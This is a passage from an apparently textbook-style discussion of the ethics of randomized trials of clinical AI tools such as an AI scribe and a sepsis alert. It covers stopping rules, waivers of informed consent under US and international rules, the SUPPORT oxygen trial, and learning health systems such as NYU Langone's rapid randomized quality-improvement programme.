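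The rule must also specify which mistake is worse. Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, because LinkedIn can detect and reverse bad features quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days in an early stage, they recommend expanding anyway. A hospital cannot reverse an injury, so it should accept a higher chance of holding back a safe system than of expanding a risky one, and it should not expand while the evidence is unclear.

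The hospital group's rule could require the trial to pause immediately if an error in a scribe's note seriously injures a patient, and to end if a monthly check shows clearly more omissions in the scribe arm. Evidence of time savings should not end the trial early, because the disagreement among clinicians is about safety. Stopping at the first impressive result would also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because the trial is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the result.

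The people who chose the system should not be the only ones able to stop it. At Uber, the developer or the software can switch off a feature when an alarm sounds. This works well for crashes, which software can count, but a clinician has to judge whether a missed allergy contributed to an admission. Many large clinical trials have an independent data monitoring committee, whose members see the results for each arm while the treating doctors do not. The committee makes the secrecy recommended in the 1976 paper on trial methods safer, because it is still watching over the patients. In the hospital group, any doctor should be able to turn off the scribe for a patient, and the technical staff should be able to pause it for everyone. A committee with no ties to the vendor or the purchasing managers should decide whether the trial continues.

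The plan should state the largest increase in omissions that the hospital would tolerate in return for the time saved. If the trial reaches its planned end, the managers should release the scribe only if the results rule out a larger increase. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a trial that is too small can miss real harm.

After release, the managers could keep a random 5% of doctors without the scribe for a few more months to see whether the effect lasts. Xu and colleagues recommend such holdouts only when there is a specific question to answer, because nobody learned anything from most of those at LinkedIn. The managers must also be able to withdraw the scribe if the result is bad. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health organisations oversee AI after release, found little direct evidence of how they retire models. The hospital group should therefore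 keep its old note templates working and confirm before the trial begins that its contract lets it cancel the licences.

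## When people may be randomized without individual consent

The hospital managers planning the scribe trial settled almost everything except whether to ask patients for consent. A scribe records conversations openly, so a patient who dislikes it can object, but other AI tools work where patients can't see them. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads medical records and alerts the clinician in charge when a patient shows signs of sepsis. The hospital shows the alerts to 100 of its 200 clinicians, chosen at random. Over three months the 200 clinicians treat 12,000 patients, and the hospital compares deaths between the two groups. Unless somebody tells the patients, they will not know that the alert exists or that chance decided whether their clinician would see it.

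### What consent protects, and why pragmatic trials strain it

Before people agree to take part in research, American rules require researchers to tell them, among other things, the study's purpose and length, its foreseeable risks and benefits, the alternatives, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). A patient who knows these things can refuse a risk that others would accept. She can also refuse because the researchers' aims differ from hers, since they seek knowledge for other people as well as good care for her. Many people think she has a claim to be asked even if the study could not hurt her, because it uses her body or her records. SACHRP's *Informed Consent and Waiver of Consent*, a committee's advice to the US health department, calls the consent requirements a "bedrock protection".

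Pragmatic trials often enroll too many patients for staff to ask each one for consent. If explaining the sepsis trial takes 20 minutes per patient, asking all 12,000 would take 4,000 hours of staff time.

Asking for consent can also distort a trial's result. Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 sets of guidelines in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*. They point out that people in conventional trials tend to be younger than other patients, with fewer other illnesses and better prospects, partly because they had to get through a consent form in technical and legal language. Suppose 20% of the patients in the sepsis trial are too ill or confused to read a form and have no relative available to sign it. If the alert saves 10 lives per 1,000 among these patients and none among the rest, a trial that required signed consent would find no benefit, even though releasing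 the alert to everyone would save 2 lives per 1,000.

Asking patients for consent may also seem odd because nobody would ask them if all 200 clinicians got the alert, which is the reason behind Smithells's complaint. Siriwardana and colleagues argue that when nobody seeks consent for a practice in ordinary care, a trial of that practice may warrant a waiver too. They mean practices that a health system chooses before doctor and patient meet, and the alert is one of these. The argument is weaker for a trial of two drugs. Doctors normally discuss prescriptions with their patients, so a trial that skipped this discussion would give patients less say than they have in ordinary care.

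### The American conditions for a waiver

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies support. Researchers have had to comply with its current version since January 2019, and that version was still in force according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, including some AI software, whoever pays for the trials. The FDA used to allow research without consent only in emergencies and a few other special cases. Since January 2024, its *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) has allowed such research under the same five conditions as the Common Rule.

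In June 2026 the US health department announced many changes to clinical trials, but none to the waiver conditions. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) describes most of the announced changes as proposals, pilots and draft guidance, on matters such as paying participants and letting one ethics committee review a trial at many sites.

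An ethics committee may waive consent only if it finds, and records, that the study meets all five conditions. The first is that the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort anticipated in it is no more likely, and no greater, than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The committee has to judge the risk that the trial adds to the danger of sepsis itself, which often kills. Patients in the control group get the care they would have had anyway. Patients whose clinicians see the alerts may receive needless antibiotics after a false alarm, or wait longer for treatment if a clinician is reassured when no alert appears.

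How much of this counts as a risk of the research depends on what the hospital would have done without a trial. If it had already decided to give everyone the alert, the trial exposes fewer patients to the alert's errors, but if it would have gone without the alert, the trial is the only reason anyone faces them. Managers who want a waiver therefore have a motive to say they were about to release the system anyway. A committee could ask for evidence of that plan, such as a signed contract or a dated decision, and should also ask whether the general release would have been acceptable. Results from shadow mode would help the committee estimate how often the alert is wrong.

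The FDA does not generally regard an invasive procedure done for research as minimal risk, though it may make an exception for a simple blood draw. If researchers change a study so that it carries more than minimal risk, the study no longer qualifies. The hospital would therefore have to go back to the committee if a vendor's update let the sepsis software order antibiotics by itself.

The study must also be impracticable without the waiver, though the FDA says it need not be impossible. A researcher's reluctance to ask is not enough. The FDA endorses earlier advice from SACHRP that convenience, cost and speed are not sufficient on their own, but that damage to the study's scientific validity can count. The 4,000 hours would therefore not justify a waiver for the sepsis trial, but the loss of the sickest patients could. Because the test applies to the study as designed, researchers have some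 room to avoid asking for consent by choosing a design that makes asking impracticable. A committee should therefore check whether another design, such as one that seeks consent from relatives, would answer the same question.

Another condition is that researchers may use identifiable information without consent only if they could not practicably do the study without that information. The hospital needs names or record numbers to link an alert to the same patient's death days later. Once the hospital's own analyst has linked them, the researchers can work with coded records, and the vendor does not need names.

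The waiver must not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the people in the study. This condition has to refer to rights and interests other than consent itself, because no study could satisfy it if removing consent counted as a loss of rights, as some members of the public argued to the FDA. The FDA suggests that a committee consider whether the people concerned would be likely to object. Patients in the sepsis trial keep the right to refuse antibiotics. The committee would have good reason to deny the waiver if the vendor planned to train other products on their records.

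Researchers must also give people further information after the study when appropriate. The FDA gives the example of a study in which researchers hide the purpose so that people behave naturally. The sepsis trial doesn't require hiding anything, but a committee could still require the hospital to tell patients the results. The FDA declined to require individual or public notice for every study with a waiver.

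American public agencies can more easily randomize people without their consent. If state or local officials run or approve a study of a public benefit or service programme, the Common Rule lets a committee waive consent when the study would otherwise be impracticable, even if it poses more than minimal risk. A state could use this exception to randomize access to an AI system that advises people on unemployment claims, although bad advice could cost someone a month's rent.

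### International guidance

The chief international guidance on waivers is the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) last revised in 2016. It allows a waiver of consent if the research would be infeasible or impracticable without one, poses no more than minimal risk, and has important social value. The sepsis trial might fail the last condition as it stands, because it has 6,000 patients per arm, while the scribe trial needed at least 10,800 to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%. A committee could fairly refuse to waive consent for a trial too small to answer its question, and ask the hospital to run it for longer.

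The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is stricter. It requires voluntary informed consent from everyone able to give it, with exceptions for research on stored data or tissue when consent is impossible or impracticable, but no general exception for low-risk trials. The sepsis trial could therefore comply with American law and still conflict with the Declaration. When opponents of the FDA's rule cited Helsinki, the agency answered that the rule upholds the principles behind such standards because it applies only when risks are very low and a committee has reviewed the study. This is a reasonable ethical defence of waivers, but it does not reconcile them with the Declaration's wording.

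The most detailed guidance on cluster randomized trials is the Ottawa Statement of 2012, whose lead author was Charles Weijer, the defender of equipoise discussed earlier. It allows a waiver of consent when the study would be infeasible without one and poses no more than minimal risk. Under the statement, researchers should also justify randomizing groups rather than individuals, which makes it harder to choose a cluster design merely to avoid seeking consent. The head of a hospital may give permission for the hospital to take part but may not consent on behalf of its patients.

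### Whether chance adds risk

Minimal risk is hardest to judge when a trial compares two accepted treatments. Random assignment can add risk if doctors would otherwise match patients to the better treatment, although defenders of such trials often argue that it adds none because patients would have received one treatment or the other anyway. Suppose that half of all patients have a 5% chance of a complication with treatment A and 10% with treatment B, and that the reverse is true for the other half. If doctors cannot tell the two groups apart, 7.5% of patients have a complication whether doctors choose the treatment or it is assigned at random. If doctors pick the better treatment for 80% of patients, 6% have a complication in ordinary care, and random assignment adds 1.5 percentage points.

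Random assignment therefore adds risk to the extent that it replaces a choice based on knowledge of the patient. It replaces no such choice in either the scribe trial or the sepsis trial, so the risk in the sepsis trial comes from the alert.

### The SUPPORT trial

This dispute became public in 2013 over a trial in very premature infants, who often need extra oxygen. Too much oxygen can damage their eyes and even blind them, while too little can harm the brain or kill. Doctors at the time commonly kept the oxygen saturation of an infant's blood between 85% and 95%, and nobody knew which part of that range was best. Between 2005 and 2009 the SUPPORT trial, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), enrolled 1,316 infants born at 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy. Researchers randomly assigned each infant to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%, and altered the oxygen monitors so that staff could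 not tell which target an infant had.

The researchers published the results in 2010. In the lower-oxygen group, 19.9% of the infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher-oxygen group. But among survivors, 8.6% of those in the lower-oxygen group developed severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% in the higher-oxygen group.

Parents had signed consent forms, so the trial did not depend on a waiver. But in March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the US health department, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, that the forms had not adequately described the foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. Parents at Birmingham had read that there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby" because all the treatments were standard care.

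OHRP reasoned that outside the trial, doctors would have used the whole range, and many infants would have spent their time in the middle of it. The trial moved each infant to one end or the other, so enrolment changed the treatment and with it the chances of blindness and death. The consumer group Public Citizen and a group of scholars led by the bioethicist Ruth Macklin supported the finding.

NIH leaders, including director Francis Collins, defended the trial, as did more than forty bioethicists in an open letter. They argued that both targets were within accepted practice and that no good evidence had shown beforehand that the lower one caused more deaths. In their view, OHRP was judging the consent forms by results that nobody had when parents signed them. Defenders also noted that infants in both arms died less often than premature infants outside the trial. This is weak evidence, because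 the infants who joined were probably healthier to begin with.

The two sides also disagreed about what to infer from the trial's main outcome, which combined severe eye disease with death. Critics said this showed that the researchers had foreseen a difference in deaths. Defenders answered that any such trial has to count deaths, because an infant who dies early cannot develop eye disease later.

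In June 2013 OHRP suspended its action against the university and promised clearer guidance. The draft it published in October 2014 kept its main position that researchers should tell participants about a risk if the trial aims to compare that risk between standard treatments and gives some people a different treatment from the one they would otherwise have had. Some of the families sued, but in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not shown that the trial injured their children. In the same year researchers pooled SUPPORT with four similar trials, covering almost 5,000 infants in all, and found a difference in death rates that doctors had not known about when they were using both targets. By about the age of two, 19.9% of the infants with the lower target had died, compared with 17.1% of the others.

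The defenders were probably right that joining the trial did not raise an infant's expected risk, given what anyone knew in 2005. But OHRP had the better argument about the consent forms. Parents were deciding for one child, whose doctor might have aimed for 92%. They would have wanted to know that random assignment could lower that target and that researchers would be counting deaths.

When deciding on a waiver, though, the committee should judge risk by what the hospital does to patients, whichever outcomes it measures, rather than apply OHRP's reasoning unchanged. If death is a risk of any trial that sets out to compare deaths, no such trial can count as minimal risk. The hospital could then get a waiver if it measured how quickly clinicians answered the sepsis alerts but not if it measured how many patients died, even though the patients would face the same alert.

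### Between full consent and none

A committee can also choose an arrangement that tells patients something or gives them some way to refuse.

| Arrangement | When patients hear of the trial | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Before it affects them | Taking part, if they object |
| Brief verbal consent | During the visit | Taking part, which requires a yes |
| General consent on admission | On arrival, in broad terms | Future research of the kinds described |
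| Public notice | If they see a poster or web page | Usually nothing |
| Results afterwards | When the trial is over | At most, further use of their data |

Under an opt-out, patients are enrolled unless they object, which keeps most of them in the trial, including many who would never return a consent form. But a patient who doesn't object may not have read the leaflet. European Union law allows a version of the opt-out for some cluster trials of medicines. Under the Common Rule, however, silence is not consent, so an American hospital would still need a waiver of consent.

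Scott Kim and Franklin Miller, Brody's co-author on the critique of equipoise, proposed brief verbal consent in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. During an ordinary visit, the doctor explains that two accepted treatments are available, that nobody knows which is better and that she would like to choose between them at random. She asks whether the patient agrees and records the answer in the notes. A committee can approve this shortened consent under the same five conditions as a waiver. At a minute per patient, brief consent would take 200 hours in the sepsis trial instead of 4,000.

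Verbal consent suits a choice between two drugs, which a doctor would discuss anyway. It suits the sepsis trial less well, because the sickest patients still cannot answer. Clinicians also know by then whether they have the alert, and those who have it may describe the trial more favorably than those who don't. That could make the patients who agree differ between the two arms. Someone outside the trial could ask for consent instead, but that would use up much of the time saved.

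A general consent form signed at admission cannot authorize a hospital to randomize a patient's care, because broad consent under the Common Rule covers only the storage and later research use of identifiable information and biological samples. If a patient refuses a request for broad consent, a committee cannot later waive consent for the research uses she refused. A general form that tells people little about what they are agreeing to also has some of the same weaknesses as a website's terms of service.

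Public notice and a report of the results protect individuals least, because neither lets anyone stay out of the trial. But they do make the hospital answerable for it, and a hospital that has to post notices of a trial is less likely to run one it would be embarrassed to explain. According to Siriwardana and colleagues, some national guidelines also let people withdraw their data after learning of a study, or provide for researchers to involve community representatives before it starts.

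For the sepsis alert, the best arrangement is probably a waiver with a plain notice on admission and an easy way to object. The software could hide the alert for a patient who objects, and the researchers could leave out her records. A few patients would opt out, but the trial would still include those too ill to answer. The hospital should discuss the plan with a group of patients first and publish the result.

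### What patients say they want

Surveys suggest that most people want researchers to ask their permission, though not necessarily on paper. *Attitudes Toward Risk and Informed Consent for Research on Medical Practices* (Cho, Magnus and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 1,095 American adults about studies of ordinary treatments. Most wanted to give permission, but most would also accept a simpler process if written consent made the research too difficult. *Pragmatic Randomized Trials Without Standard Informed Consent?* (Nayak, Wendler and colleagues, 2015) found that most Americans preferred written or verbal consent to a general notice, even for low-risk trials. These answers favour Kim and Miller's approach over a bare waiver. But they mostly concern treatments that a doctor would discuss with a patient, and people may feel less strongly about software that runs in the background.

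The FDA also considered a paper on how often people refuse to join studies, which concluded that many people included under a waiver would have refused if asked, and that waivers should therefore be rare. The FDA replied that refusals depend on factors such as how people are recruited and whether they trust the institution, and that researchers could not reasonably establish beforehand what a majority would decide. Refusal rates probably do overstate how many people object to being included. A patient may decline because he is tired or dislikes forms, yet not mind if the hospital studies its alerts. Still, the FDA accepts that a committee should consider whether patients would find a study acceptable, and a hospital can learn this with little effort by asking a few dozen of them.

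### When clinicians are randomized and patients bear the effects

The sepsis trial randomizes clinicians, but the assignment may affect whether their patients live or die. For *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators from trials of AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. On consent, the investigators doubted whether patients understood how widely their data might be shared beyond the trial, and whether ethics committees were ready to assess AI. They also noted that the balance of risk and benefit may differ between groups, and that the risks are hardest to estimate for people who were underrepresented in earlier tests. A committee that finds that the sepsis alert poses minimal risk on average should therefore ask about the risk to patients on whom nobody has tested it.

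Youssef and colleagues observe that AI both aids thinking and changes how a clinic works. This limits what a patient's consent can do. A patient who asks her clinician to ignore the sepsis alert still cannot opt out of a ward where nurses spend part of each shift answering alerts about other people. The study had 11 interviewees and covered one kind of AI, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also does not settle who must consent when clinicians are randomized.

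Under the Common Rule, both the clinicians and the patients can be research subjects. A person is a subject if an investigator obtains information about her by intervening or interacting with her, or uses private information that identifies her. The clinicians are therefore subjects if the researchers control what appears on their screens and record how they respond, and the patients are subjects if the researchers use their identifiable records. A patient whose records the researchers never use might not be a subject, but a false alarm could harm her just as much, so an ethics committee should consider her safety too.

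Clinicians face different risks, since a log of the alerts they ignored could reach a manager or a lawyer. The Ottawa Statement requires researchers to seek consent from professionals who are research participants unless the trial meets the conditions for a waiver. But if sceptical clinicians refuse, the trial will measure the alert only among colleagues who like it, and clinicians may find it hard to say no to their employer. CIOMS (2016) allows waivers for health workers in some circumstances but still requires researchers to notify them of the study.

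An employer can require its staff to use new software, but this does not entitle it to use them as research subjects without any protection. The hospital could keep each clinician's results from managers and promise not to use them in appraisals. As with the scribe, clinicians must stay free to depart from their assignment for a particular patient. Draft British guidance from 2014 allows this, according to Siriwardana and colleagues. A clinician can consent only for herself, so the hospital needs either her patients' consent or a waiver that covers them.

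## Learning health systems and their critics

The sepsis trial needs consent or a waiver only because it is research. It might need neither if the hospital's ethics committee classed it as quality improvement, meaning work to improve an organisation's own practice. Committees usually review such work less strictly than research.

Some bioethicists think too much depends on whether an activity is labeled research. Their starting point is the learning health system, which produces evidence as a routine part of giving care. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called on health care leaders to build such systems. A hospital of this kind would routinely compare patients with and without a new AI tool when introducing it, just as it would train staff to use it.

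Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) set out in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* what such a system and its patients would owe each other. In a companion article, they attacked the existing division between research and treatment. According to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of them was the main architect of the ethical framework they wanted to replace.

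### The line between research and treatment

American regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, or knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. Faden, Kass and their colleagues argued that this definition no longer separates research from ordinary care. Hospitals systematically collect data on routine treatment because regulators and insurers require it. Generalizability is also a matter of degree. A surgeon who tracks her patients' complications learns something about her next patients, and the same data from a national health plan apply to millions of people. Most American children with cancer are treated under research protocols, so their treatment also produces generalizable knowledge.

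The group also argued that the research label is a poor guide to danger. About 40,000 women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant outside any trial, on weak evidence, while only 1,000 received them in a trial. In the trial, the procedure showed no benefit over standard treatment and caused considerable harm. No research ethics committee protected the 40,000, because their doctors were giving treatment rather than doing research. Yet concerns about research oversight almost halted the expansion of a programme that prevented catheter infections in intensive care and had saved thousands of lives.

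These cases show that labelling an activity "research" or "treatment" is a poor guide to its risk, but not that the two are the same. A regulator could keep the distinction and still require review of risky, unproven treatments. Wendler and Johnson (2016), in *When clinical care is like research*, point out that ordinary care also burdens current patients for the sake of others, for example when trainee doctors practise on them. They favour review and consent procedures that cover both.

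### Seven obligations

Faden and Kass's group replaced the question "Is this research?" with seven obligations, which they did not rank.

| Obligation | Who bears it | Question about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | Clinicians, researchers, managers, payers | Does the trial remove a choice that patients value? |
| Respect clinicians' judgment | Researchers, managers, payers | Can clinicians ignore the alert, or look for sepsis without one? |
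| Give each patient optimal care | Clinicians, managers, payers, and researchers who treat patients | Will anyone get worse care than they would have had? |
| Avoid nonclinical risks and burdens | Clinicians, researchers, managers, payers | Could records reach people who should not see them? |
| Address unjust inequalities | Clinicians, researchers, managers, payers | Does the alert work for patients who already get worse care? |
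| Learn continuously | Clinicians, researchers, managers, payers | Is the trial sound, and will the hospital use the result? |
| Contribute to the common purpose of better care | Patients | May the hospital expect patients to take part? |

The duty to learn resembles the one London derives from a doctor's duty of care, but it also falls on hospitals and insurers. Faden and colleagues base it on control, since only the people who run health care have the patients and records needed for the learning. Faden and colleagues apply the duty to new software that supports clinical decisions, and say that an institution adopting it should commit to studying systematically how it affects patients. They do not require randomization, so a hospital could meet the duty with another method that gives a reliable answer.

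The Incidental Economist's blog post *The learning health care system* objects that the group states a moral framework without arguing for it. That is too harsh, since the group argues that health systems must learn in order to make care just, make it good, and stop its cost from damaging the economy. But these are reasons for a system to learn, and showing that any particular patient has to help takes a further argument.

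### The sepsis alert under the framework

The hospital would first ask whether its trial is a learning activity. It is, because it involves patient care and aims to find out how to improve that care. This is true whether the managers call it research, quality improvement or quality assurance.

Next, the hospital would compare the care patients can expect in the trial with the care they would probably get otherwise. Faden and colleagues give the example of a computer prompt that tells clinicians to double-check a dose, and suggest that patients may benefit from the test itself. A sepsis alert is less certain to help, so managers would need good results from shadow mode first.

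They would then consider patient choice. Patients have strong views about some decisions, such as whether to have surgery, and few about others, such as how often the laboratory repeats a blood test. The framework lets a hospital study decisions that patients have few views about without asking each patient, and the choice of alert software is probably one of them. The trial's existing safeguards for clinicians' judgment and patients' names would meet two more of the framework's obligations.

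The control group raises a harder problem, because if the hospital runs the alert in shadow mode on control patients, its computers will hold warnings that no clinician sees. Largent (2019), in *Of Drowning Children and Doubtful Analogies*, discusses a similar difficulty faced by James Sabin and his colleagues, who worried about harm to control patients while designing a trial to reduce the underuse of blood thinners in people with an irregular heartbeat. Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems*, describe an argument by Morain and Largent that the usual ways of handling such findings do not suit trials in which patients don't know they are enrolled.

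Doctors already know that blood thinners help many of the patients in Sabin's case, but nobody yet knows whether acting on the sepsis alert helps, so the hospital need not reveal the hidden alerts while that is uncertain. If its analysts find a definite error, such as a prescription for a drug to which the patient is allergic, they should tell the clinician at once. Before the trial, the managers should write down which findings they will act on.

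Finally, the hospital would decide whether to seek consent. The framework requires it to tell patients in general terms that it is always learning, and to seek their consent whenever an activity "might have a negative impact on the quality of care" or add burdens. Read literally, this would require consent for almost any AI tool, since almost any could make care worse. The group probably means that consent is necessary when patients can expect to do worse on balance. On that reading, the sepsis trial could go ahead with only general disclosure if the shadow-mode results were good.

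The framework is looser than the American waiver conditions because it does not require the hospital to show that asking for consent is impracticable, but it also imposes a stricter requirement, the duty to learn. A hospital that gave the alert to all 200 clinicians without studying it would violate that duty, even though it would need no waiver today.

### Different aims and different protection

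Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, support learning health systems and want to remove unnecessary regulation, but they deny that this requires giving up the distinction between research and treatment. In their view, critics of the distinction sometimes repeat confusions that were common before the Belmont Report, the 1970s statement of principles behind American research rules. They add that these critics overlooked the relationship between doctor and patient. A patient normally assumes that her doctor recommends something for her sake, so if the doctor is also recruiting for a trial, she may trust the recommendation more than she should.

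The two sides disagree about how to protect patients, not about whether to combine research with care. Miller himself argued in 2011, with Emily Largent and Steven Joffe, that integrating the two could improve care for present and future patients. Morain, Joffe and Largent later wrote in *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent From Their Own Patients?* that features of contemporary research are a reason to reconsider the traditional advice against doctors recruiting their own patients.

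Jansen (2025) defends the distinction with a test based on clinical equipoise. She asks whether a doctor who cared only about the patient would have any reason to advise against taking part. If two hospitals routinely use different accepted treatments and researchers begin to collect the results, nobody's care changes, so patients need no more elaborate consent than before. But if a trial forbids doctors to switch a patient who reacts badly, a caring doctor would hesitate, and the researchers need full research consent. The sepsis trial passes the test if experts are uncertain about the alert and clinicians may still check any patient for sepsis.

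Jansen and Faden's group would therefore often agree about when a hospital must ask for formal consent, but they disagree about what it must tell patients. Jansen thinks patients should always know they are in a trial, even one that doesn't require formal consent. Faden's group would accept general notices that the hospital learns from patient care, without telling patients about each study. Jansen's rule is better for a trial that may affect whether patients live, since a patient who later discovers the trial has good reason to distrust the hospital. The hospital could satisfy this rule by telling patients about the trial in a plain notice on admission.

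The difference in aims also matters more in some learning systems than in others. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf et al., 2020) describes four degrees of integration between research and care. In the first, a hospital makes ordinary studies easier to run and join, and patients still knowingly enter them. In the second, it routinely analyses patients' records, which leaves their care unchanged but puts their privacy at risk. In the third, an algorithm uses earlier patients' results to guide the treatment of later patients, whose results then refine it. The fourth builds randomization into routine care. The third and fourth also carry physical risks.

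A randomized rollout of the sepsis alert belongs to the fourth degree. A hospital that released a self-updating alert to every clinician would already be at the third, because it would be treating patients according to hypotheses it was still refining. Anyone who objects to the trial because it uses patients to produce knowledge should also object to that release. Wouters and colleagues conclude that a hospital can choose among these degrees instead of accepting or rejecting the whole idea.

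### What patients owe

Medical ethics has traditionally treated taking part in research as generous but optional. *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* contrasts that view with the view that people who benefit from research ought to contribute to it. Faden and colleagues take the second view and give two arguments. The first is that everyone has an interest in good, affordable care, which requires information from nearly everyone. The second is that patients benefit from evidence that earlier patients supplied, so they should supply some in return. Paying fees or taxes is not enough, because money cannot replace the information.

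One objection is that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for, such as treatments tested in trials before they were born. The objection has force against a duty to accept serious risks, but the group claims no such duty. They say patients need not join a trial of a new device, but should answer questions about their care or let a hospital study their records with names removed. When helping is so little trouble and widespread refusal would make everyone's care worse, it seems unfair to refuse without a reason.

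A randomized AI rollout lies between these examples, and the group does not say exactly where. It holds that patients have a duty to take part in activities that may acceptably proceed without their express consent. A hospital therefore cannot cite this duty as its reason for not seeking consent. It first has to show on other grounds that consent is unnecessary.

The group also makes taking part in learning a condition of being a patient in such a system. This would be fair if people could easily go elsewhere, but many have only one hospital within reach, and a patient brought in with sepsis has not accepted any conditions.

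The argument from reciprocity is weaker still for people whom the system excludes. An uninsured man may come to the emergency department once, supply data for the sepsis trial and never be able to afford the hospital's ordinary care. Faden's group answers that the conditions for a duty are probably met in integrated health systems with secure records and ways of changing care in response to what they learn. That answer limits their claim a great deal, because most American patients would then have no such duty yet. Califf and colleagues, who include Faden and Kass, report that reviews have found only a handful of American institutions doing this kind of learning, on a small scale.

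Selling the results also weakens the duty to contribute. According to Califf and colleagues, health systems have little financial reason to share data with one another and are often motivated to sell it to brokers. Profit alone does not cancel the duty, since companies also profit from drugs that patients need. But if the vendor of the sepsis alert keeps the results secret and uses them only to sell its product, patients have contributed to its revenue rather than to a common purpose. The hospital could prevent this with a contract that preserves its right to publish the results.

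### Randomized quality improvement at NYU Langone

NYU Langone's programme of ten randomized projects in a year is a working example of a learning health system. In *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) explain that the health system had been making thousands of phone calls and showing doctors millions of alerts without knowing whether any of it worked. In 2018 it began testing these services through random assignment or a close substitute, such as odd and even record numbers.

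| What they tested | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of an alert about quitting smoking | 15,353 visits | Best version told doctors they could bill for the advice |
| New version of a flu vaccination alert | 1,028 hospital stays | No difference |
| Letters about overdue preventive care | 3,457 patients | No difference |
| Phone calls after leaving hospital | 3,267 patients | No difference in later hospital use or in patients' ratings |
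| Community health workers in the emergency department | 2,314 patients | No difference in later hospital use |
| Scripts for calls about annual check-ups | 300–400 patients a round | Small improvement each round |

The projects also uncovered mistakes. The flu alert appeared 91,168 times during the 1,028 stays, about 89 times per stay, and sometimes appeared in the operating room. Because the team had randomized patients, almost every nurse saw both versions, which made their effects harder to compare. For the smoking alert, the team randomized whole practices instead.

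The phone calls may have prevented a few returns to hospital despite the "no difference" results. If 15% of patients would otherwise have returned within 30 days, a comparison of 3,267 patients could reliably detect only a fall to about 11.7% or lower. Still, a manager deciding whether to keep paying for 19,000 calls a year has good reason to want a larger effect than a few prevented returns. The audience at Horwitz's 2020 talk, summarised in NIH Collaboratory's *Creating a Learning Health System Through Randomization* (2020), discussed whether statistical significance is always the right threshold for such decisions.

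The team at NYU Langone Health cost less than $350,000 a year, and Horwitz and colleagues say it can pay for itself. It had completed 15 trials by March 2020, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NYU Langone Health Uses Randomization to Study Quality Improvement* (2020), and *Using Rapid Randomized Trials to Improve Health Care Systems* draws lessons from more than 20. In 2024, NYU Langone Health's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* web page invited staff to propose new projects.

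NYU's ethics board decided before the first project that the work was quality improvement. It reasoned that the risks were minimal, people involved in the patients' care ran the projects, the health system would quickly adopt whatever worked, the lessons were likely to be local, and the aim was to spread practices that doctors already recommended. Patients and clinicians could not opt out. Where possible, the team chose services that already could not reach everyone. Community health workers, for example, had been reaching only 7% of eligible patients, so assigning them at random did not reduce the number of patients served.

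Horwitz and colleagues exclude from NYU's light review any project that tests whether a clinical intervention is itself safe or effective, and say that such tests should be clinical trials. Under their rule, a hospital could compare two wordings of an established sepsis alert with light review, but would need a clinical trial to test whether a new alert saves lives. NYU's approach is therefore not a precedent for releasing a new sepsis alert under the same light review.

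### Relabelling research

Quality improvement gets lighter review than research, which gives managers a reason to label their research as quality improvement. Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues (2015), in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, argue that nobody can reliably tell the two apart. Both can use rigorous methods, and a health plan that tests a change in one region usually hopes to apply the result in others. Asking project leaders what they intend doesn't help, because they may shape their answers to avoid review.

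NYU's review board justified light review partly on the grounds that the lessons would be local, yet the team registered its projects publicly and planned to publish most of the results. Publishing was the right thing to do, and a rule that counts it against a project encourages teams to keep their results secret. The projects' low risk was a much better reason for light review than the supposed narrowness of the lessons.

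Faden's group can reply that a hospital gains nothing by relabelling a project, because the seven obligations in their framework apply whatever the project is called. But the group left the details of oversight for later work. Without an outside reviewer, the managers who bought the alert would judge whether they had met their own obligations.

Fiscella and colleagues propose a way to fill this gap. The leaders of any improvement project would send a summary of about one page to a trained reviewer, who would have a week to approve the project or refer it to a committee. A second person would audit a sample of the decisions. The reviewer would probably approve new wording for the smoking alert but should refer the sepsis trial to the committee. The proposal adds some work for projects that now escape review, which seems reasonable if the first step stays short. However, *Gathering speed and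 countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* warns that judging local improvement only by research standards can weaken the duty to improve care.

### Learning without acting

A hospital can run a good trial and then ignore the results. *Genomic testing in healthcare* describes a later argument by Kass and Faden that respect for patients requires more than consent. They argue that a learning health system should also involve patients in deciding what to study, be open about its studies, and be accountable for putting the results into practice.

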